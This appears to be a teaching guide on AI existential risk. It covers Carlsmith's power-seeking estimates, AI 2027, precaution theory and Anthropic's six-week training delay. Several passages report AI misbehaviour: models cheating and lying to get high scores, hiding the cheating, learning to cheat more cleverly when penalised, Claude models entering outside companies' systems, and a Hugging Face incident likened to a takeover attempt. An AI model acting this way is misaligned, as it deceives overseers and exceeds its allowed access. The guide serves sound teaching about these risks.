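| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
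| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **5%** | **65%** | **0.00002%** | **1%** |

Students can follow Carlsmith's calculation down the column. After each premise the running total is 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and finally 5.1%.

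The rows are more useful than the totals. Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree on whether people will be able to build such systems, and they give the same answer on the last premise. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems will be much harder to build, and by a factor of 190 on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. Two students with opposite conclusions should be able to debate faster if each fills in a column first, because they will see which premises to argue about.

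Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough estimate. Trying low and high values for the premises gave totals between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. That estimate has no end date and does not specify power-seeking systems, so students shouldn't plot it with the 5% and the 2022 figure as one trend.

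### Do long chains make risks look too small?

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought the method itself pushed the answer down. This objection shares its name with an online article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, whose main example is a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%.

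By late March, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures for the last two would have implied at most a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 75%. Trump's success in the early stages showed that he was stronger than Silver had supposed, so the estimates for the later stages should have been higher. That adjustment is very hard to make in advance, when the early successes are still hypothetical.

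The article describes two further problems. People avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can lower an estimate. If a student splits each of the seven power-grid steps in two and again gives every step 80%, the total falls from 21% to about 4%, although the story hasn't changed. People also treat a stage as necessary when events could bypass it. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem in his own argument and would add perhaps a percentage point or two to his estimate for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

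The last two rows of the table give the objection some support. Kokotajlo's overall figure is well above the product of his six answers, and the superforecasters' overall figure is five times the product of theirs. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because multiplying a group's median answers does not generally give its median overall figure, even if each member's answers are consistent.

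In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method, which he had used for an estimate that drew the same criticism. He argues that people estimating something large and uncertain have little to go on, and that building a model makes them think through the steps. One famous failure is also weak evidence of how often the method fails. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not consider this much of a safeguard, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises.

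In class, it is probably best to have students write down a direct estimate, then break the argument into steps and multiply their probabilities. If the two answers differ, they have to decide which one to change and say why.

### AI 2027

The scenario students are most likely to have come across is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next. China steals one of the models, and the two countries race. By late 2027 the company's systems are far more capable than people and show signs of misalignment. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, which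 leaves a small group with enormous power.

The scenario is hard to classify as either a forecast or an illustration. The introduction calls it a "best guess", so it is more than an illustration. But a scenario with hundreds of details is almost certain to get some of them wrong, and publishing two endings doesn't assign a probability to either. The project publishes separate forecasts of particular milestones, which can be scored.

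The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, first moving them later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Kokotajlo's median for one milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A median of mid-2028 means Kokotajlo thinks the milestone is as likely to come after that date as before it.

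*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the project, adds that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted. A class can turn this into dates. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen after about 27 to 34 months, between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The update states that the project's forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who expects a pause or strict regulation should expect later dates, even if they accept everything else in the model.

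A scenario's close match with events so far does not confirm its ending, because the part readers can check is mostly about AI's abilities rather than its goals.

The main criticism of the original timeline model is about how it extended the trend in time horizons. In one version, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on, a total of 40 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon by then. This happens whether AI can initially do tasks that take one minute or one week, so today's abilities hardly affect the date. titotal argued that neither the data nor the theory justified giving such a curve so much weight.

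An infinite horizon only means that AI does better than skilled people at tasks of any length, so it is less absurd than it sounds. METR's estimate of the doubling time has also roughly halved, which is consistent with the early part of such a curve but also with a single jump to a faster steady rate. The project's new model, published in December 2025, still includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes.

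AI 2027's forecasters disagreed from the start about when superhuman coders would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected them to take about three times longer than the project's own forecasters did. A teacher who says "the AI 2027 team predicts" hides a disagreement that students could learn from.

### How Harvard students discussed it

Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard assigned AI 2027 for its first week in autumn 2025, alongside Narayanan and Kapoor's essay arguing that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. Three of the students, Jay Chooi, Natalia Siwek and Atticus Wang, published notes on the discussion.

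One objection to AI 2027 was that its many specific details seem arbitrary. In response, the notes describe it as different from a conventional forecast. It is one path someone might reach by starting from reasonable beliefs and repeatedly asking what the next step would look like, and not necessarily the most likely path. This is a sensible way to read a scenario, although it is somewhat at odds with the phrase "best guess" in the introduction. It also leaves open how different the other paths would be, which the class could discuss.

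Another student objection was that the dates are unrealistic because society adopts new technology slowly. Wang replied that the danger in the story comes from competition and from AI that companies may use only inside their own laboratories, neither of which requires the public to adopt anything. This exchange is the most useful in the notes because it identifies an assumption on which the two readings differ. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals but weaker for a company improving its own software. It matters again later in the story, when the AI needs factories and robots.

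The students also asked why chip export controls were not the authors' top priority, given how much of the danger comes from the race with China. Kokotajlo answered that even a two-year American lead would be wasted, probably because China would steal the models and because American companies would speed ahead rather than use the time to be careful. That answer depends on a prediction about how companies and governments behave, which students can challenge without technical knowledge.

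### Barak's plot of possible futures

Scenarios are easier to mistake for forecasts once someone turns them into numbers. To introduce the course, Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) plotted nine possible futures for the next decade by economic growth and life expectancy, from "AI Utopia" to "AI Catastrophe". Barak labelled the plot illustrative and explained that the figures were an interpretation by o3, an OpenAI model, and not predictions by the people cited. An appendix lists all the figures.

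Students can use the appendix to check the figures. In the catastrophe scenario, life expectancy falls by 3 years annually from the fourth year. The total o3 gives is 30 years, but over a ten-year period it should be 21. The same scenario allows for up to 7 billion deaths, yet the world economy shrinks by only 30%. In another scenario, a gain of 0.25 years annually minus 0.5 years lost to crises is given as a net loss of 0.8 years, but over ten years it should be a gain of 2.

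The scenarios also leave out parts of their sources. Carlsmith's report appears under catastrophe, although he had estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 and did not project economic growth. AI 2027 appears under a "technofeudal" future in which people live 5 years longer, with no mention that nearly everyone dies in its other ending.

Barak's caption and appendix make these checks possible, and other teachers should include similar ones. The plot could mislead people if someone pastes it into a slide without its caption, because points on a graph look like measurements and their positions don't show that a language model chose them. Teachers who want a similar plot could write "invented for illustration" inside it or leave numbers off the axes.

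### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, students make the decisions in a scenario instead of reading about them. The best-known exercise on AI risk is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years while facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. Its organisers have published lessons from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Recurring themes include the destabilising effect of AI races, strained agreements, the importance of cybersecurity and sudden crises that change everyone's plans.

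The organisers can reasonably claim to know what players tended to do and which dilemmas they found difficult, but they can't infer from this what real governments would do. Players know that nobody will be hurt, they have hours rather than months, and many signed up because the subject interests them. The rules matter even more. If the designers make secret research faster but riskier than shared research, games will often end in disaster unless players cooperate. That result partly reflects what the designers assumed, so seeing it in 43 games with similar assumptions would not independently confirm it.

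Similarly, because AI 2027 drew on war games, a student can't cite those games as independent evidence that its story is realistic.

Teachers can partly check whether players learn anything from the game. Before the game, each student writes down what they would do if a monitoring system raised an alarm that might be false. They answer again a week later, and the teacher compares the reasons they give. Comparing these results with those of a parallel class that spent the same time discussing a written case would show whether the game added anything.

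The power-grid story works well in a single lesson. One group plays the grid company, another the AI supplier, a third the regulator and a fourth a hospital that needs electricity. Halfway through, the teacher announces that the system has ignored an instruction and that switching to manual control would mean several hours of power cuts. Afterwards, students sort what happened into decisions they made and outcomes the teacher imposed. If the teacher had decided beforehand that the system was misaligned, its misbehaviour counts as an imposed outcome.

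### A procedure for any scenario

The same four steps work for a published scenario, a film or a story that students write themselves. AI 2027 is the example here.

1. **Label it.** The teacher says who wrote it, when, and what it is for: "This is one story about how AI could develop, written in April 2025. Its authors called it their best guess and have changed their dates since. We are using it to find out what would have to be true."
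2. **List its assumptions.** AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with co-author Eli Lifland, covers several that students can start from, such as how many AI companies there will be, what the systems will want and whether they can align their successors. Students mark the assumptions without which the ending would change.
3. **Pair it with a contrasting scenario.** The second story should be about as detailed as the first, or the more vivid one will seem more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly argument, so students may need to write a month-by-month version of it.
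4. **Ask what early evidence would separate them.** Students should do this before looking for any evidence, and choose things that they could observe within a year or two.

The fourth step is the hardest, because much of the evidence that students suggest first fits both stories. A table helps them notice this.

| What we might observe | AI 2027 | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests rise quickly | Expected | Also possible |
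| Hospitals take years to let AI act unsupervised | Also possible, since the early steps happen inside AI companies | Expected |
| Each new model takes less time and human work to build than the last, for several years | Expected | Surprising |
| AI does most of the research work, but progress does not speed up | Surprising | Expected |

Only the last two rows distinguish the stories. Students can turn those rows into scored questions, though companies may not publish the information students would need. If companies don't publish it, the class has found something worth asking them to disclose.

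## Teaching precaution when the probability is unknown

After a class has analyzed a scenario, somebody usually asks what people should do about it. The teacher can't say how likely a loss of control is, and some students will take that as a reason to do nothing. Others will say that a catastrophe on this scale justifies any measure that might prevent it.

Most students reason sensibly about unknown probabilities at home. A family with an old gas boiler buys a carbon monoxide alarm without working out the chance of a leak, because the alarm is cheap and a leak could kill them. They don't move out, although that would protect them better.

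A closer comparison comes from biology, where in 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, most of the work resumed under safety rules, which regulators later relaxed. The feared outbreak never came, but that doesn't show the scientists were wrong to wait, since they could not have known this at the time and the wait was short.

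### Weak and strong principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against serious harm before the science is settled. Its versions differ so much that a class should write down which one it means.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify which measure to take.

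The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under it, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their possible harmful effects. Applied to AI, this rule would stop any company from training a more capable model until the company fully understood what the model might do. No company can currently meet that standard.

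Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in a 2005 book that the strong version forbids both acting and not acting. Suppose a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its effects are fully clear. That protects patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease while they wait, so the strong version prohibits refusing the drug as well as approving it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle only to the dangers that come easily to mind.

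Students can reproduce the problem in ten minutes. Half the class applies the strong rule to "train the next model" and the other half applies it to "stop training". If both halves look hard enough for possible harms, each will conclude that the rule prohibits its option.

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but considers it close to a truism. It is still worth teaching as an answer to students who reject precaution because the risk is uncertain.

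### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue a stronger principle by limiting when it applies. The rule is to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call maximin. Gardiner took three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls, and added the fourth:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
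2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the safest option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition and arguably meets the first. The second is the hardest to meet. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases cares a great deal about the gains, so a permanent ban fails the condition for that person. A six-month delay gives up much less and might pass. But if a delay only lowers the chance of extinction, the worst outcome is still possible, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the delay. Gardiner's rule therefore suits measures that remove the worst outcome, and few proposals about AI do that.

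Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of the principle seem to agree on the fourth condition, that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The exact line is hard to draw, but a class can at least ask which steps in the argument for a threat have some evidence behind them. Several steps in the loss-of-control argument do, unlike a story in which an AI system reverses gravity.

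Other philosophers doubt that any single rule is adequate. *There is no core to precaution* responds to Gardiner with examples from navigation, where people take precautions in many ways that can't be ranked from weak to strong. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a mathematical argument by Martin Peterson that the precautionary principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once stated precisely. A teacher doesn't have to settle this debate, but it is a good reason not to present the principle as a formula that produces answers.

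### Steel's proportionality

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answers Sunstein by requiring precautions to be proportional, which he defines as both consistent and efficient. A measure is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also condemn it. It is efficient if no cheaper consistent measure would achieve the same aim.

Suppose the class applies the rule "Prevent any catastrophe that has a scientifically plausible cause" to the power-grid story. Switching off all the grid's software tomorrow would fail the consistency test, because hospitals could lose power, which is also a catastrophe with a plausible cause. Making engineers practise manual control would pass the test. If two drills a year protect the grid as well as ten, two is the more efficient choice.

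This largely deals with Sunstein's objection. The strong principle forbids everything because it requires almost no evidence of harm, and some possible harm always exists. A rule that counts only harms with a plausible cause, including harms from the precaution itself, will usually leave some options open. It still doesn't determine how much a reduction in risk is worth.

### The threshold rule

A little algebra helps with that. Suppose a loss of size H has probability p, and a measure costing C removes a fraction e of that probability. Without the measure, the expected loss is pH. With it, the expected loss is (1 − e)pH, and people also pay C. The measure is worthwhile if the saving, epH, is larger than C. Dividing both sides by eH gives the threshold:

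p > C/(eH)

C and H must be in the same unit, which can be money, lives or anything else the class agrees on. In the example below, which uses invented figures, H is 1,000 and e is 0.1, so each measure removes a tenth of the probability. The measure with C = 1 might be keeping a full crew of engineers at the power grid on every shift, and the one with C = 0.05 might be a regular drill.

| Probability of the loss | Expected saving | Costly measure (C = 1) | Cheap measure (C = 0.05) |
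|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Not worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| 1% | 1 | Breaks even | Worthwhile |
| 10% | 10 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |

The costly measure is justified if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and the cheap one if it is above 0.05%. The expert medians for AI catastrophe fall between 0.1% and 10%, and the cheap measure is justified at every estimate in that range. Students can therefore agree on it even if their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Whether the costly measure is justified depends on whose estimate they accept.

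A student who can't decide which experts to believe can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. If the student gives the 10% camp a one in eleven chance of being right and otherwise accepts 0.1%, the overall estimate is exactly 1%, and the costly measure breaks even. Most students expect that reaching this point would take far more trust in the worried experts. This method can be abused, because giving a little weight to whoever names the highest figure will raise anyone's average, so students should have to explain why each camp deserves its weight.

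Classes tend to argue about the probability, p, and accept the drill's effectiveness, e, without question, although e is often just as uncertain. If the drill removes only 1% of the probability, the threshold for adopting it rises from 0.05% to 0.5%, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should reject it. Debating e is often more useful, because people can test a drill.

Someone may also ask why anyone would pay for the full crew if the drill also removes a tenth of the risk. If the two guard against the same failures, nobody should. If they guard against different ones, the drill leaves only 90% of the original risk for the crew to reduce, so the crew's threshold rises slightly, to about 1.1%.

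### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares two options at one moment, so it ignores what people might learn later. A company can cancel a drill next year if it proves pointless, but extinction is permanent. When two measures score about the same, the possibility of learning more is a reason to prefer the one that is easier to undo. Precautions can also be hard to undo, for example when a law creates an agency whose staff and budget depend on that law.

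A measure can also create new risks. If it adds a probability q of some other loss K, the saving epH has to exceed C + qK. Suppose the drill has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster as large as the one it guards against. That adds 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 to its cost and triples its threshold to 0.15%, so the drill is no longer worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to strict controls in *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

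Finally, the rule adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them. A ban on a medical AI system may mainly hurt the patients the system would have helped, while everyone shares the protection. Going ahead can also be unfair if a company's investors take the profits and people in other countries share the danger without having a say. In the power-grid role-play, the teacher can ask the hospital and the grid company separately what they would pay for the same precaution. Their answers will probably differ, and the class then has to decide whether adding them is fair.

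### The comparison with Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that people should believe in God even if they think it very unlikely that God exists, since they would gain an eternity in heaven if right and lose little if wrong. In *Existential Threats*, a lecture for a course on generative AI safety at the University of California San Diego, Wang (2025) writes this argument on a slide as "Prob(God Exists) * Infinity" and asks whether the same logic explains why people should worry about existential threats. This is a good question for a class, and the answer depends on which argument for worrying the students have in mind.

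The comparison holds if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad. As H grows, the threshold C/(eH) shrinks towards zero, so every measure with any chance of helping passes, whatever it costs. An infinite H also makes it impossible to choose between measures, because a yearly drill and a worldwide ban both have infinite expected value.

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that if the only support for a danger's probability is that nobody can disprove the danger, a similar argument can be made for the opposite conclusion. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. Likewise, any precaution might conceivably cause its own catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a philosophy student's essay, works through Manson's argument and notes that it defeats only the rule that any possible catastrophe demands action, not weaker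 versions of the precautionary principle.

Wang's slide also includes Pascal's assumption that a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. Anyone who says "it can't hurt to be careful" about AI makes the same assumption and should have to estimate C.

The comparison with Pascal's wager fails for the argument in the table above, because the loss is finite, the costs of precaution are taken into account, and the probabilities run from one in a thousand to one in ten. Insuring a home against a smaller chance than one in a thousand is considered ordinary prudence. Evidence can also favour one side of this argument, whereas it can't decide between Pascal's God and Manson's. For example, researchers can test whether a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent and whether it causes problems of its own.

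Some arguments fall in between. If students count everyone who might ever live, H could be a trillion instead of 1,000, and the costly measure's threshold drops to one in a hundred billion. No evidence about AI could show that the risk is smaller than that, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much the student values future people. Valuing them that much is a respectable view in ethics, but a student who holds it should say so and not present the conclusion as a finding about AI.

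A quick way to check a student's argument for precaution is to replace AI with something absurd. If the argument would work equally well for wearing green socks to prevent an alien invasion, it has the form of Pascal's Wager and needs either evidence or a limit on how much people should give up for the precaution.

Wang ends the lecture by asking students whether they are an "AI Doomer or Boomer". A student who accepts a light precaution but rejects a burdensome one is neither, so a teacher using the slides might replace that question with one about a particular measure.

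### The evidence dilemma

The threshold rule takes the probability as given, but governments also have to decide whether to wait for a better estimate. The International AI Safety Report describes this choice as an "evidence dilemma." Bengio and colleagues say it arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments commissioned the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. But nobody knows how likely loss of control is, and the report does not recommend particular policies.

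Older students can calculate whether it is better to act now or wait. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and a year of research would reveal which. The costly measure from the earlier table saves 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, and it costs 1 in both. Acting now therefore loses 0.9 or gains 9, an average gain of 4.05. Waiting a year, and then acting only if the risk turns out to be 10%, gains 0 or 9, an average of 4.5. So waiting is better, as long as the measure works just as well a year later. If waiting reduces the measure's benefit by more than 9%, for example because the harm might happen first, it is better to act now.

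The calculation also assumes that the research succeeds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades. Karnofsky proposes that companies adopt rough precautions early and keep revising them, much as they release early versions of their products. The main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Such commitments are often vague and poorly justified at first, so Karnofsky suggests that critics look at how often a company revises them and whether it eventually answers the questions it has left open.

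That is a sensible standard for a first draft, though it could excuse a company that revises its promises mainly to weaken them. Students should check whether the newer version of a commitment is stronger or weaker than the older one. They will have plenty to compare, because Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these risk-management efforts are still voluntary.

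Another approach is to prepare for strict measures without adopting them yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, argue that the United States should now take "low-regret" steps, meaning ones with little downside if the risks prove overblown. They want the country to be able to slow automated AI research later if it becomes dangerous. They also stress that slowing AI could delay new cures. Their proposal is close to the cheap measure in the table, provided that the preparations really are cheap and that governments don't use the new powers for something else.

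A class can write an if-then commitment for the power grid. A first attempt might be "If the system ignores an instruction, engineers will take over." Other students then look for gaps, such as who decides that the system ignored an instruction, how quickly the engineers must act, and what has to happen before the system gets control back. The commitment should also set a date for the class to review it.

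### Anthropic's six-week training delay

A recent decision by Anthropic gives students a real precaution to assess. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main purposes, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, the company will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January.

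The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, and that the model probably underestimates this slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable, and Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows the modelled result for each.

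| Measure | Modelled median delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that the waiting rules would postpone superintelligence by 37 days with a 14-day wait and by 126 days with a 60-day wait. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. They also note that even the 126-day delay is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

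The figure of 2 to 3 days measures time, whereas the e in the threshold rule measures how much of the risk a precaution removes. Students could misread the figure as proof that the delay is worthless. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities still arrive on the same day. A much longer delay might achieve very little if nobody used it to improve anything.

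Rearranged, the rule supports the delay only if e, the share of the risk it removes, exceeds C/(pH). Suppose the delay's cost, C, is 0.05 on the scale where the loss, H, is 1,000. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support the delay if it removes more than 0.5% of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, it would have to remove more than 5%, which is a lot to expect from a six-week delay at one company.

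Well-informed people disagree about what such a delay can achieve. Amodei (2026) repeats the view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for this. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, six weeks of alignment work would remove very little of the risk, though better security might still help.

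How much the delay sets Anthropic back is just as hard to estimate. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, and that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

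A longer delay by one company could create a new risk by letting a less careful rival take the lead. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough odds. In the example, things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stopped alone and the rival took over, the chance of failure would double from 20% to 40%. The argument depends on Anthropic being the more careful company, which its rivals would dispute. The risk of a rival taking over also explains why many proposals require companies to stop together. Fudan University summarises one in which leading laboratories in several countries would pause under the same conditions, with effective verification.

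The principles lead to different conclusions about the delay. The weak version permits it, because a lack of proof that the next model will be dangerous is no reason to go ahead in November. The strong version would forbid the January start as well, because six weeks will not bring full understanding. Under Steel's efficiency test, the 14-day rule looks better if the aim is to gain time, but it does less to protect the model's weights from theft.

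On balance, the delay is fairly easy to defend as a precaution that requires little sacrifice and that Anthropic can end whenever it likes, but hard to defend as a way of slowing AI down. For a final exercise, students can list what Anthropic would have to publish in January for outsiders to judge how much risk the delay removed. Good answers would include which attacks on its weights would have succeeded in November but now fail, and which alignment tests the company has added to its requirements for the new model.

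## Presenting expert disagreement fairly

Amodei and Lifland both know AI development well, yet they disagree about whether good decisions could soon make its risks very small. A teacher can reasonably let students reach their own answers to that question. But some questions have a known answer. For example, it is known from the logs that Claude models entered outside companies' systems. Lessons on long-term risk usually contain both kinds of question, so teachers need a way to tell them apart.

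### Which questions to present as open

In a 2008 article, *What Should We Teach as Controversial?*, the philosopher Michael Hand defends the "epistemic criterion", under which a teacher should present a question as controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing views on it. If the evidence and arguments clearly favour one answer, the teacher should teach that answer and explain why it is right. If teachers instead treated a question as controversial whenever enough people disagreed about it, a school in a town full of flat-earthers would have to present the shape of the Earth as an open question.

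Diana Hess, who has studied discussions of political issues in American classrooms, stresses that a question's status as open or settled can change, which she calls "tipping". Americans once debated whether women should vote, but a teacher who presented that as an open question today would seem very odd. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Hess and Paula McAvoy separate empirical questions from policy questions. This distinction is useful in teaching about AI because settling a fact rarely settles what to do about it. A class can agree that AI agents have tried to hide cheating and still disagree about whether governments should slow AI development.

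Applied to long-term AI risk, these ideas give roughly the following results.

| Question | How to teach it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Have AI systems taken harmful actions that nobody intended? | Settled: yes | Companies have published the incidents |
| Do AI systems sometimes hide things about their work? | Settled: yes | Researchers have seen it in experiments and in ordinary use |
| Were the AI models on sale in September 2026 an extinction threat? | Close to settled: no | Even Coxon and Hubinger said they were not |
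| Will people permanently lose control of future systems? | Open | Only some steps of the argument have evidence |
| Can anyone be certain of the answer? | Settled: no | Nobody has evidence that would justify certainty either way |
| Should governments slow AI development? | Open | The answer also depends on costs and values |

Some colleagues will object to treating permanent loss of control as an open question. Those who are worried about it may think the argument is strong enough to teach as true, and sceptics may think it doesn't deserve a hearing. Under Hand's rule, each side would have to show that the other is unreasonable, which is harder than showing that it is probably wrong, and neither side can do that at present.

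People can still defend either side of an open question with bad arguments, and a teacher should correct those arguments equally firmly on both sides. A person who says "It's only a program, so someone can always unplug it" overlooks that copies may be running on other computers and that hospitals may depend on the system. A person who says "Anything cleverer than us would want to get rid of us" assumes a motive without giving a reason for it.

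### False balance and the climate comparison

False balance means giving two positions equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. The standard example is newspaper coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of them gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it. Climate scientists largely agreed by then that humans contribute, so these articles made the science look much less settled than it was. The journalists were mostly following a professional habit of quoting both sides.

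Teachers can also create false balance on the settled parts of AI risk, for example by inviting one speaker to say that AI models sometimes conceal things and another to deny it.

The comparison with climate science does not hold for the question of how likely a permanent loss of control is. Climate scientists have temperature records, well-tested physics and broad agreement about the cause. AI researchers have nothing equivalent, and their estimates vary widely. It is therefore fair to give both a worried researcher and a sceptical one a full hearing. Counting experts is also less informative here, because their percentages are mostly personal judgements.

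Money is another difference. Fossil fuel companies had an obvious interest in casting doubt on global warming, so asking who paid for a claim was often useful. AI executives such as Amodei and Huang, by contrast, publicly disagree about the danger.

A two-sided debate can also mislead by leaving out the views in between. If Soares debates someone who dismisses the idea, the class won't hear from a researcher who puts the risk at 5%, or from the Nordic experts who thought too little was known to estimate it. Three or four short readings would represent the field better than a debate between two opposing views.

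### The main positions and their reasons

Some researchers expect people to lose control of AI unless something changes. Soares is the best known of them, but Paul Christiano's argument is easier to teach because it draws on recent evidence. He presented it in November in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. Current training produces models that pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

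Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident developed much as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. A sceptic could accept everything Christiano says about cheating and still doubt that future systems will take those two further steps.

Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be around 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. A student who writes "Christiano says 50%" has left out the condition. Christiano hopes people will do better than that, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies and thinks developers should probably slow down now.

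Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. However, they think its effects depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to know whether institutions could make trials faster. They favour many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and adapt, the most neglected.

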